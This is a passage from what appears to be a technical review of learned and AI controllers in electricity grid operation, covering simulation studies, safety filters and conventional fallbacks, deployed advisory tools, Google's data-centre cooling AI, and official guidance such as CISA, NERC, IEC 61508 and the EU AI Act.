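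The 2020 round was much harder. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes 24 week-long test scenarios on a 118-bus grid or one region of it. On one track, an automated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. On the other, the share of renewable energy differed from what the programs had trained on. A program scored 0 if it did no better than taking no action, 80 if it completed every scenario, and up to 100 if it also saved energy.

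A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks with reinforcement learning, scoring 59.3 and 51.1. Second place on the renewables track, with 49.3, went to a rule-based program that simulated a list of 200 possible actions and chose among them. The ten best programs on each track all simulated actions before taking them, so none relied on learning alone. In nine of the 24 weeks with the opponent, no leading program lasted the full week. Nearly all of those weeks were in winter, when demand was high.

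Under the rules, a scenario ended as soon as any customer lost supply. A program therefore got no credit for cutting power to one district to keep the rest supplied, and the competition could not test graceful degradation.

Later programs improved, but *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reports that even the best ones failed over 30 percent of the test scenarios. According to *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024), the 2023 winner used a rule-based program to narrow down the actions, trained a neural network to imitate it, and then refined the network with reinforcement learning. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) found that training against an opponent lowered the programs' rewards but made their results more consistent.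 The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in its own experiments on the 14-bus grid that programs still struggled against an opponent.

### A safety filter on small and large grids

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, used the competitions' simulator, Grid2Op, to measure the effect of adding a safety filter to a learned controller. The controller chooses between doing nothing and disconnecting one line. The filter simulates each choice one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98 percent of its limit, the filter blocks the choice and the controller does nothing.

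Malik compared a single-level controller, which picks actions directly, with a two-level one, in which a learned upper level sets a goal for the network and a fixed lower level carries it out. All training took place on the 14-bus grid. Each test ran for up to 200 five-minute steps, or about 17 hours, and ended early if the grid collapsed.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Blocked actions per test |
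|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, no fault | Single-level, no filter | 164.3 | 92% | none |
| | Single-level with filter | 187.6 | 89% | not given |
| | Random actions with filter | 102.1 | 96% | not given |
| 14 buses, line outage | Single-level, no filter | 50.4 | 121% | none |
| | Single-level with filter | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two-level with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large unseen grid | Single-level, no filter | 200 | 88% | none |
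| | Filter only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two-level, no filter | 200 | 98% | none |
| | Two-level with filter | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The outage test gives the best evidence for the filter, because the single-level controller survived three times as long with it. But lines still exceeded their limits, with an average peak loading of 114 percent. A likely reason is that the filter's fallback is to do nothing, which leaves the grid overloaded if the outage has already overloaded another line. A Simplex design would require a fallback that can bring the grid back within its limits.

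The two-level controller got through all 20 outage tests without a collapse, but the filter blocked only one action in every four tests, so something other than the filter probably explains most of this result. Malik reports no outage result for the two-level controller without a filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. With only 20 tests, the true failure rate could also be as high as one in seven, at 95 percent confidence.

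Every version survived to the end on the large grid, including the one with no safeguard. This is encouraging for learned control because none of the versions had trained on that grid, but the test was too easy to show whether a safeguard helps survival. On another unseen grid, the two-level controller with its filter lasted 190 steps on average. Malik concludes that single-level learning is insufficient and that neither the hierarchy nor the filter is enough alone. The outage test partly supports this conclusion, but the large-grid test does not.

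Malik's description of the large grid is inconsistent, which is another reason for caution. It gives 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

### A controller with two checks and a conventional fallback

The design in Shamseldein's *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) falls back on the conventional load-frequency controller, whereas Malik's filter falls back on doing nothing. This makes Shamseldein's design closer to Simplex. The simulated grid is a simplified model of the north-eastern United States and neighbouring areas, with 140 buses, 233 lines and 48 generators. To imitate a grid with more renewable energy, Shamseldein replaced the 14 largest generators with wind turbines that contribute almost no inertia.

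The AI is a decision transformer, a neural network of the type used in language models. It predicts the next control action from a target score and the last 3.2 seconds of readings and actions. Shamseldein trained it on 12 simulated hours of the conventional controller's operation, adding random noise to the controller's commands so that the training data would include good and bad results. The network sets the output of every plant ten times a second, while the governors continue to operate as a lower layer of control.

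Each proposal must pass a line-flow check and a simulated-frequency check. The following invented case shows how the algorithm rejects a proposal. The generators have a total rating of 30,000 MW and, as in Shamseldein's grid, enough stored rotational energy to supply that rating for 3.1 seconds.

1. The program adds the latest readings to the network's history. The network proposes new outputs that together come to 2,000 MW less than before.
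2. The line-flow check adds the predicted change on each line to the flow measured there. The line closest to its limit carries 800 MW and would carry 860 MW. Its emergency rating is 1,000 MW, so the proposal passes.
3. The frequency check treats the whole grid as one rotating machine and simulates the next second. The frequency would fall by 60 × 2,000 / (2 × 3.1 × 30,000), or about 0.65 Hz, to 59.35 Hz. This is below 59.4 Hz, where load shedding would begin, so the proposal fails.
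4. The program discards the entire proposal and sends the conventional controller's command to the plants.
5. A tenth of a second later, the network makes a new proposal and the checks start again.

The algorithm does not check commands from the conventional controller, which is trusted because the industry already uses such controllers. It also does not count rejections or keep the conventional controller in control for a minimum time, so a faulty network could keep making proposals indefinitely.

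Shamseldein tested the design in 22 simulations of 40 seconds each, less than 15 minutes in total. Twenty had random jumps in demand, and the other two had the loss of a line between areas and an extreme jump in demand. The checks overrode 0.78 percent of proposals. The AI reduced the accumulated control error, a measure that combines deviations in frequency and in flows between areas, by over 99 percent. However, the conventional controller's error was already close to zero, and Shamseldein concedes that the percentage could mislead on its own. The lowest frequency was 59.407 Hz with either controller, and the AI's generating costs were about 2 percent higher. The simulator itself forces supply and demand to balance at each step, so it cannot show much difference in how well the controllers hold the frequency.

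The fallback was more useful when conditions changed:

| System inertia | Proposals overridden |
|---|---|
| 5.2 seconds (original grid) | 99.9% |
| 4.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| 3.1 seconds (grid with 14 wind turbines) | 1.6% |
| 2.1 seconds | 11.5% |

On the original grid, the conventional controller provided practically all of the control, and the frequency stayed within its limits. This is graceful degradation of the AI, because the grid lost the AI's contribution but kept its power supply. The result is also a warning about the AI, which became useless on a grid with more inertia, even though such grids are normally easier to control. Shamseldein attributes this to training on the low-inertia grid, but that explanation is incomplete because the training simulations varied inertia from 3 to 8 seconds, a range that includes both values at which the AI failed.

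Retraining also changed the results. One retrained version had 14 percent of its proposals overridden, and another had 95 to 100 percent.

The design's response to losing a line is mostly unknown. Shamseldein tried to simulate the loss of 20 generators and 20 lines, one at a time. All the generator cases worked, but in 19 of the 20 line cases the software that calculates power flows found no solution. Shamseldein attributes the failures to the software and the test grid. They leave most of the N-1 rule untested for lines, but they are not evidence that the controller would have caused a blackout. The frequency check treats the grid as one machine, so it cannot detect two areas swinging against each other.

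### Learned control after faults

Shamseldein's AI mainly does routine balancing, whereas Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, trained one to act only after a fault. It is a graph neural network, which takes the layout of the grid as part of its input. It adjusts the admittance of the remaining lines, which is a measure of how easily they carry current, and chooses only once which lines to adjust and by how much. The experiment used a simplified British grid with 54 buses and 114 lines.

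Park and colleagues removed one line at a time in 105 simulations, leaving out the lines whose loss would split the grid. They measured the disturbance over the next ten seconds as

Ξ = average over time of [mean(ω²) − (mean(ω))²]

where ω is the deviation of each bus from the normal frequency, and the means give more weight to buses with more inertia. The AI reduced Ξ by about 53 percent on average. It concentrated on severe faults and mostly left minor ones alone, although it made one minor case slightly worse. On an artificial grid of similar size, the reduction was about 55 percent.

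This is evidence that learning can help in an emergency, because the AI found useful combinations of adjustments in a single calculation. It also worked with only a few of the devices that adjust lines, which cost about $20 million each. A version trained with just five devices did about as well as the original did with the same five.

Ξ measures how far parts of the grid swing against each other, so it would be zero if the frequency fell by 1 Hz everywhere at once. The 53 percent cut in Ξ therefore doesn't show that the AI could cope with the loss of a power station. Because Ξ is based on squares, the cut corresponds to swings roughly a third smaller. Park and colleagues compared the AI with no control rather than with a conventional controller, and tested it on the same 105 faults they had used to train it. There was no separate safeguard. They acknowledge that they have not tested it on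 several faults at once or on a full-size grid.

Load shedding allows a more direct comparison because grids already have fixed rules for it. These rules can disconnect too much or too little. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) points out that they also ignore backfeeding, in which a district with many solar panels sends power into the grid, so disconnecting it makes a shortage worse.

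After a fault, stalled air-conditioner motors can keep the voltage low for several seconds. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that rule-based load shedding may then cut off essential loads unnecessarily. In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) reported that a learned controller acted faster and more effectively than the traditional voltage relay.

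*Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (Justin and Paternain, 2024) studied low frequency on a 68-bus grid with 16 generators. The AI starts from a state in which at least one line fault from a set list would push the frequency outside 59.5 to 60.5 Hz. It can disconnect 5 percent of the load at any of seven large supply points, and repeat this up to four times. After each round, a separate trained classifier predicts whether the grid could withstand every fault on the list.

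The training balanced safety against the amount of load disconnected. With no weight on safety, the AI made 55.5 percent of the unsafe test cases safe, according to detailed simulation. With the highest weight, it made 92.2 percent safe but disconnected about twice as much load. The roughly 8 percent of cases that remained unsafe are a good reason to keep the relays armed as a backup.

Justin and Paternain report that their method outperforms conventional schemes. But their AI disconnects customers in advance so that the grid can withstand a fault that may never happen, whereas conventional relays disconnect them only after the frequency falls. A fair comparison would have to include all the hours in which no fault occurs and the relays disconnect nobody.

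Engineers can also improve the fixed rules without machine learning. *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) calculates relay settings that would disconnect as little load as possible when supply and demand differ by 25 percent, and adds a limit to prevent excessive shedding in smaller disturbances. A learned scheme should outperform relays with optimized settings like these as well as relays with older settings.

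In some emergencies, the AI's advantage comes from preparing for them. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) compared learned control of batteries with a fixed rule and with mathematical optimisation. The fixed rule kept the batteries about half full and had the highest operating costs. The learned controllers cost more to run than the optimiser because they stored extra energy in case a storm cut a line, which the optimiser did not do. That reserve could be well worth the extra cost for a waterworks or a hospital.

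### RAND's game among operators

Most of these experiments have one AI in charge, but in a real electricity market, many companies could each use their own. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, modelled that situation in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025).

The players are companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers. Generators pay for what they produce, buyers earn money from consumption, and everyone pays a penalty when total supply and demand differ. The sum of all these payoffs, which Tapia and colleagues call social welfare, is the model's measure of how well the grid performs. In each round the model disconnects some players from the communication network at random and picks one player to revise its plan. If that player is connected, it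 chooses action *a* with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u(a) is the payoff from the action, T determines how strongly the player favours high payoffs, and the sum covers all the actions it can choose from. A player usually picks a good action but occasionally picks a bad one. If it has two options and T × u differs by 5 between them, it picks the worse one about once in 150 turns.

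Tapia and colleagues assume that people can evaluate only small changes and prefer to avoid large ones, so companies without AI can choose only actions close to their current one. Companies with AI can choose any action the model allows. The experiments include from one to twelve AI users of each type, with 50 runs of the game per set-up and 1,000 rounds per run.

With one AI user of each type, welfare rose slowly towards its best level, close to zero on the model's scale. With a few more (three of each type in the figure's labels, but six in the text), it rose faster and stayed high. As the number of users increased further, welfare rose faster still, but a growing share of runs later fell towards about −4.5 million. In the team's version of the original model, no run recovered after reaching that level.

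The drop starts when a company with AI makes a rare mistake and changes far too much at once. The next company to move may be unable to compensate, or may make a mistake of its own. A company limited to small changes can make only small mistakes, which others can easily correct. When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI users to small changes as well, welfare settled at about −970,000. This was well below the average of about −15,000 with few AI users, but the runs no longer collapsed to the worst level.

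The result supports limiting how far any controller may move a plant at once, as in the invented rule of 50 MW in five minutes. It is weak evidence about AI itself, because "AI" in this model means only a wider range of choices. People or ordinary software with the same freedom would cause the same drop. All players had that freedom in the original model, and most runs that left the best level there also ended up at the bad one.

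The model also has no overloaded lines or cascades, so a fall in welfare does not represent a blackout. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and they suggest that other algorithms might not have the problem. RAND released the work as a working paper without formal peer review. On the other hand, companies that bought the same AI product could make the same mistake together, which the game does not test because its players make mistakes independently.

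### How far the results carry over to a real grid

The experiments differ in how hard they tested their controllers.

| Experiment | Disturbances tried | Safeguard and its model | Faulty data, attacks or delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik | Line outages | Filter that uses the simulator's own model | None |
| Shamseldein | Changes in demand, loss of generators, very few line losses | Two checks that use simplified equations and the simulator's data | None |
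| Park and colleagues | The 105 single-line faults used in training | None | None |
| Justin and Paternain | Faults on selected lines | No separate safeguard; a classifier trained on simulations judges safety | Missing readings |
| Tapia and colleagues | Bad choices by other players | Limit on the size of changes, in some runs | Random loss of communication |

In each case the researchers chose the disturbances in advance. Even the opponents in the competitions' simulator follow preset rules. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes an opponent that disconnects a line from a fixed list, then waits before attacking again while the simulator automatically restores the line. By contrast, a storm can take out several lines and leave them down for days. Simulations like these can show that a controller handles a known problem,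 and they can expose a bad design with little effort, as Malik's outage test did, but they cannot measure how often a controller will fail in an emergency that nobody thought to simulate.

A filter that uses the simulator's own model has an unrealistic advantage, because its predictions are right except when unforeseeable events occur. Malik's filter allows lines to reach 98 percent of their limit, so if its model underestimated the flow by 3 percent, a line predicted to be at 98 percent would be at about 101 percent. Shamseldein's line-flow check is more realistic because it uses an approximation. When Shamseldein compared it with a full calculation, the largest error on any line was 3.33 MW for a 300 MW change in output. But both calculations used the same description of the grid, so the comparison would not reveal a wrong line rating or a breaker wrongly listed as closed.

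The choice of comparison matters just as much. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) tested learned controllers on 500 new patterns of demand, and they scored far better than a "business as usual" policy. But unlike any real control room, that policy never adjusted most of the generators to follow demand, which explains most of its poor score. The rule-based program that came second in 2020 was a much stronger baseline, and it lost by less than two points.

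The most serious gap is the lack of tests with faulty data. Shamseldein lists delayed and corrupted readings as future work. Suppose the flow reading in the example of the rejected action freezes at 800 MW while the line carries 980 MW. A proposal that adds 60 MW would pass Shamseldein's line-flow check at 860 MW, but the line would then carry 1,040 MW, above its rating of 1,000 MW. The controller and the check would both fail because they rely on the same wrong reading, and tests with perfect readings cannot reveal this common-cause failure.

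A few researchers have started to study how grid controllers cope with unreliable readings. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) used a program to alter the readings a learned controller received on the 14-bus grid, and identified which readings were most vulnerable. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) used a statistical method to correct noisy readings of demand. With the corrected readings, a simple fixed rule kept the simulated grid running substantially longer, so better data can help without any change to the controller.

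Justin and Paternain removed the readings from a quarter of their buses and found that the effect depended on the classifier. One type estimated that the AI had made 99.0 percent of cases safe, when detailed simulation gave 83.6 percent. Another underestimated the share, giving 53.7 percent against 76.0 percent in simulation. A graph neural network was much closer, with 88.2 percent against 89.6 percent. The first classifier would be the most dangerous on a real grid, because it would classify unsafe states as safe when operators had also lost some of their readings.

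## Deployed systems and official guidance: the limits placed on AI

AI mostly has an advisory role in control rooms, according to companies' and laboratories' own documents from 2025 and 2026. These documents are better evidence than simulations of what a grid company will trust AI to do on a real grid, because simulations only show what an AI controller can do on a test grid.

### Advice in the control room

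In August 2025, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, described two machine-learning forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and the other how much power large flexible customers will draw, up to a week ahead. Both tools average the results of several models and use a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Most errors came from bad input data in the program that sets each power station's output. ERCOT's existing rule-based check was slow, and some errors could go undetected for more than six months. This is a sensible use of AI because a false alarm wastes only staff time, while the errors the tool looks for already affect power stations.

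California ISO, the state's grid operator, has gone further with language models. Its *2025 Year in Review* describes a pilot project with the software supplier OATI to help staff coordinate planned maintenance. Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026) that the system is now in daily use, though his account is based on a conference panel that OATI organised.

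According to Khuhro, the operator receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night, several AI agents now check more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. They compare each request with past outages, look for modelling errors and possible market effects, and write reports for the reviewers. Other agents answer questions about procedures and watch critical outages during the day. The reviewers can see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

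Khuhro gives no error rates and doesn't say how many of the 40 hours the system saves. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* described the project during testing, when the operator was still working out how long reviews took without AI. Errors matter more than the time saved. Suppose five of the 500 requests would leave the grid unable to withstand the next failure, and the AI misses one in ten of those. A dangerous request would then reach the reviewers without a warning about every two days. They could still catch it, but only if they checked unflagged requests as carefully as they did before the AI was introduced.

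The only miss rate in these documents comes from a teaching example. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Faruk Dziho of Texas RE, which monitors compliance with reliability standards in Texas, trained a model to predict which buses on a 180-bus test network had risky voltages. The model missed five of the 21 risky buses in the test data, or 24 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 47 percent. Dziho says that the example is a proof of concept based on a single snapshot of the network, and that Texas RE doesn't run any such model.

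Other organisations are still experimenting. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for control-room operators that NLR (formerly NREL), an American national laboratory, is developing. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes a related alarm tool that runs on the control centre's own computers and needs no outside cloud service. ISON reports that system operators can also build assistants that answer questions about desk procedures. PJM, which had tried several uses of AI by 2024, concluded in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI's potential would "not be fully realized overnight".

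The clearest cases of AI directly controlling electricity networks are still the two Stewart and colleagues describe: Entergy's automatic rerouting in Louisiana and the wildfire detector in California that can trigger a line's disconnection. ERCOT thinks language models could recommend load shedding in emergencies, but presents this only as a possible future use. It also warns that these models are unreliable in critical applications because their output is probabilistic and they are not built around physical principles.

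Khuhro's panel discussed a partial remedy from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which has designed agents that use conventional power-flow software to test a recommended action against further failures. This would catch some bad advice, but the laboratory's representative warned that stale data could still lead to invalid answers and possibly to cascading failures.

### Google's cooling system

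The best-documented case of direct control is in buildings. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the fans, pumps and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Two years later they let a new version change the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it worked:

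1. Every five minutes, the AI, which ran in the cloud, collected readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI discarded actions in which it had little confidence, along with any that broke the safety limits set by the data centre's operators. From the rest, it chose those that would use the least energy.
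4. The cloud system sent the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.
5. If the AI still broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules would take over.

The handover between controllers was gradual, to avoid a sudden jump in the settings. This design has most parts of a Simplex architecture, including a fallback that staff already knew and a separate check on site. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, but they are not eight independent layers. The AI produces its own confidence estimate, so that estimate would not count as an independent layer under the rules of layer-of-protection analysis. The cloud and local checks run in different places, but a wrong temperature reading could cause errors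 in both unless the local system has its own sensors.

The move to direct control began when operators complained that following the recommendations took too much effort. A recommendation every five minutes would mean 288 a day, and checking them at two minutes each would take more than nine hours. A grid company that starts by using AI only for advice may face the same pressure to let it act. It would be safer to build and test the fallback before that happens.

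Gamble and Gao report that energy savings, measured against the plant's past performance, rose from 12 percent when direct control began to about 30 percent nine months later. They deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. These figures are Google's own. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the earlier advisory system's savings at around 40 percent, but that figure may not use the same measure as the 30 percent.

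Few public sources describe how Google has used the system since. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Google deployed DeepMind's neural networks across its global fleet from 2016 and cut cooling energy by 40 percent. That figure matches the one for the advisory system, so the magazine may have combined the two versions, and its report is weak evidence of how many sites AI controls today. Google also planned in 2018 to widen the AI's operating range as the technology matured, which would make the original safety record less relevant to the later system.

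### Why cooling is easier to protect than a grid

A cooling plant changes much more slowly than a grid. In a hypothetical data centre, the servers give off 10 MW of heat and the cooling circuit holds 300 cubic metres of water. If an AI error removes a tenth of the cooling, the water warms by about 0.05°C a minute and takes around 105 minutes to warm by 5°C. The AI makes its next 20 decisions within that period, and staff have time to intervene.

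On the invented 5,000 MW grid, suddenly losing a tenth of the supply would take the frequency to 47.5 Hz in four seconds if nothing responded. An AI that acts every five minutes wouldn't take its next reading in time. The air in a server hall can also heat up within minutes if the fans stop, but a cooling failure that fast calls for local automatic controls in any case.

If the cooling plant's operators are unsure, they can also usually cool more than necessary, which is safe and adds little to the electricity bill. Grid operators have no such safe direction, because frequency can be too high or too low. If a data centre gets too hot, its owner can move computing work elsewhere or shut down some servers, but a grid company that disconnects a district cuts off homes, waterworks and hospitals that it does not own.

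Google's system is therefore good evidence that a company can run an AI in closed loop and keep a conventional controller ready, but much weaker evidence that the same arrangement would save a grid in an emergency.

### The guidance from CISA and its partners

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's cyber agency and their partners is the most direct official treatment of how infrastructure companies should limit AI. It is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, imposes no requirements.

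**Return to conventional control.** The agencies want every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. They also want companies to set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. The agencies let each company choose the figures.

A company needs different thresholds for gradual and sudden failures. A weekly accuracy score could show that a demand forecast has become less reliable since new solar panels were installed. It would not help with the frozen measurement in the invented hydroelectric example, because that failure requires a limit on individual commands.

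**New failure states.** An AI adds ways for a plant to fail, and the agencies advise companies to include these in their existing safety and incident procedures, together with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. For the hydroelectric plant, the new entries might include:

- The AI orders a harmful change while all the physical equipment is working.
- The AI stops, and the plant keeps following its last command.
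- The AI restarts with old data and resumes control.
- The monitor wrongly rejects the AI and hands control to the fallback during a peak in demand.

The second of these is easy to overlook because nothing appears to change at first. An operator may see a steady output and assume the controller is still working.

CISA and its partners advise companies to limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a person in the loop, citing safety and delay. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI does change control logic directly, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes of state as points where a person can intervene. On a grid, this advice keeps AI mostly in the slower layers of control.

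They also prefer systems that send data out of the operational network without giving the AI permanent access to it. This is a strong safeguard for an advisory system, since an AI that can only receive data can't move a valve itself. Google's cloud-based cooling AI could not work this way because it had to send commands back to the plant.

**Language models.** The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Language models can invent plausible but false information, and operators may act on it. ERCOT's idea of using them to recommend load shedding is a borderline case. The operator would formally make the decision but, with only a minute to check the recommendation, might have little choice except to accept or ignore it. It would be safer to use the model beforehand to help write and test the load-shedding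 plan.

CISA and its partners advise companies to compare false alarms with how often the real problem occurs. Suppose, for example, that an AI monitors 1,000 generators, of which five will fail within 30 days. If it detects 90 percent of those and gives a false alarm for 2 percent of the healthy machines, it produces four or five correct warnings and about 20 false ones. Although the AI classifies 98 percent of the machines correctly, fewer than one warning in five is real, and staff may start to ignore its warnings.

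The agencies expect that, as companies gain experience, they can shift their software thresholds from fixed set-points to detecting unusual patterns. This suggestion deserves more caution. Pattern detection can find faults that a fixed limit misses, but it is harder to verify and may depend on the same data as the AI. A company should use it in addition to fixed limits, not as a replacement.

The guidance is based on expert judgement and gives no failure rates for AI in real plants. BP, several cybersecurity companies and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it, and its recommendations fit well with older engineering practice. The agencies acknowledge that most international AI standards address office and business computing rather than physical equipment. They also consider it an open question whether current methods of explaining an AI's decisions are adequate for this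 setting.

### Reliability rules in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. In November 2024 it also published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations. The American Public Power Association's summary links the paper to the rapid growth of AI products and the grid's increasing complexity. Dziho's later slides recommend having humans review AI's advice and fitting AI into NERC's existing standards, which would make those standards the main source of binding limits.

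Those standards were mostly not written with AI in mind. A February 2026 blog post on Energy Central notes that NERC's cybersecurity standards contain nothing for or against AI, but that companies still aren't free to use it wherever they like. ERCOT thinks some definitions in these standards may need revision before grid companies can use cloud computing for important systems. Khuhro's panel was more optimistic and pointed to cloud-based control-room software that had been shown to comply.

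NERC's standard EOP-008, which deals with the loss of a control centre, is a much older kind of rule and is more useful for designing a fallback. It requires that the main and backup facilities not depend on each other for the functions that the reliability standards demand. Operators must also test the backup plan every year, running on the backup for at least two hours.

This is close to what a fallback for AI needs, but the rule would let a company run the same learned dispatcher at both control centres. The centres would have separate buildings, power supplies and communications, yet a gap in the training data could make both dispatchers give the same bad order. The yearly test would reveal this only if it included a period without the AI, which a company could add to the existing exercise at little extra cost.

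### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 cover equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. They rate a safety function at one of four levels, based on how often it may fail when needed. At the lowest level, it may fail between once in 10 times and once in 100, and at the highest, less than once in 10,000.

In its list of software design techniques, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety integrity levels. It recommends graceful degradation at the lower two levels and highly recommends it at the upper two. A designer who uses a technique the standard advises against has to justify the choice.

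The advice about AI concerns only the safety function, so a chemical plant may still use a learned controller for normal production if a separate safety system can stop the process. IEC 61511 requires this separation unless the ordinary control system also meets the safety standard. The standard also normally requires a manual way to trigger the final safety devices, such as shut-off valves, without going through the safety system's computer, so manual shutdown depends on less equipment than automatic shutdown.

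A power station can follow this approach for its boiler or turbine. It is harder to apply to a whole grid, which has no safe shutdown.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these texts that regulates AI in infrastructure by law. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight, among other duties.

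These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also set a later date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

It can be hard to tell which grid systems the Act covers. The text adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned controller that sets power-station output seems to fit the second part. But the Act's introductory notes describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, the Act would more clearly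 cover a monitor that checks the AI than the AI that runs the plant. It is even less clear whether the Act covers forecasting tools, although a bad forecast can leave a grid without enough reserve.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and says that technical redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans". It therefore allows a fallback but does not always require one. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can override them, or halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. A stop button on a closed-loop grid controller can meet that condition only if another controller is ready to take over.

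### What the texts require of a fallback

The texts differ most in how they treat independence and testing.

| Text | Legal force | Independence | Tested fallback | Simpler emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | Suggests checks with other sensors | Return to conventional or manual control; no test schedule | Suggested by the choice of fallback, but not required |
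| NERC's EOP-008 | Mandatory for grid control centres | Main and backup facilities must not depend on each other | Yearly test of at least two hours | No; the backup must meet the same reliability standards |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Through national law, contracts or company policy | Safety system separate from ordinary control | Regular tests of safety functions | Manual shutdown that bypasses the safety computer |
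| EU AI Act | Mandatory for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No specific rule for the fallback | Backup plans are an option | Ability to stop in a safe state |

None of these documents states as a general rule that emergency control should depend on fewer measurements, links and computations than normal control. IEC 61511's provision for manual shutdown comes closest. A grid company could comply with the AI Act and follow CISA's advice, yet have a fallback that needs the same sensors and network as the AI. To avoid that, the company should list everything the fallback depends on, remove the dependencies it shares with the AI where possible, and test the fallback with only the remaining dependencies switched on.

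The IEC standards and EOP-008 are better models of independence for AI than the newer texts, because they apply to the equipment as a whole and require regular tests. CISA's guidance adds what they lack, particularly thresholds for leaving AI control and the new ways an AI can fail. The separation of the safety system and the yearly test are based on long experience with conventional equipment. These documents contain no comparable record for AI, so extending the rules to it still depends on engineering judgement.

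### The records that are missing

The published measurements are mostly about efficiency, such as Google's energy savings and the eight minutes that California's agents need each night. To judge the safeguards, an engineer would need different figures:

- how many commands or recommendations the AI gave, and how many the checks rejected
- how many dangerous ones got through, including those that later layers corrected
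- how often the fallback took over, how long the change took and whether it worked
- how often the checks rejected a safe command
- whether the AI and its fallback ever failed for the same reason

Companies would also have to report how much their systems changed over the period. Long operation without an accident can't replace these records. An AI that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, but most of them come in normal conditions and don't test the fallback. If the fallback took control 30 times in that year and worked every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in ten, at 95 percent confidence. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from planned tests.

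## Blackout investigations: how layered defences held or failed

Conventional safeguards have a much longer public record than AI controllers and their fallbacks, because governments and grid operators investigate large blackouts in detail. Three of these investigations cover the blackouts in Iberia in April 2025, Great Britain in August 2019 and North America in August 2003. They are case reports on grids that AI was not running, so they cannot provide a failure rate for learned controllers. But they examine real faults on full-size grids, which simulations cannot do, and they identify the mistaken assumptions behind each layer's failure.

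### Iberia, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply, affecting more than 50 million people. An expert panel of 49 members, led by engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, investigated for ten months. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) finds no single root cause and calls the event the first European blackout due to overvoltage.

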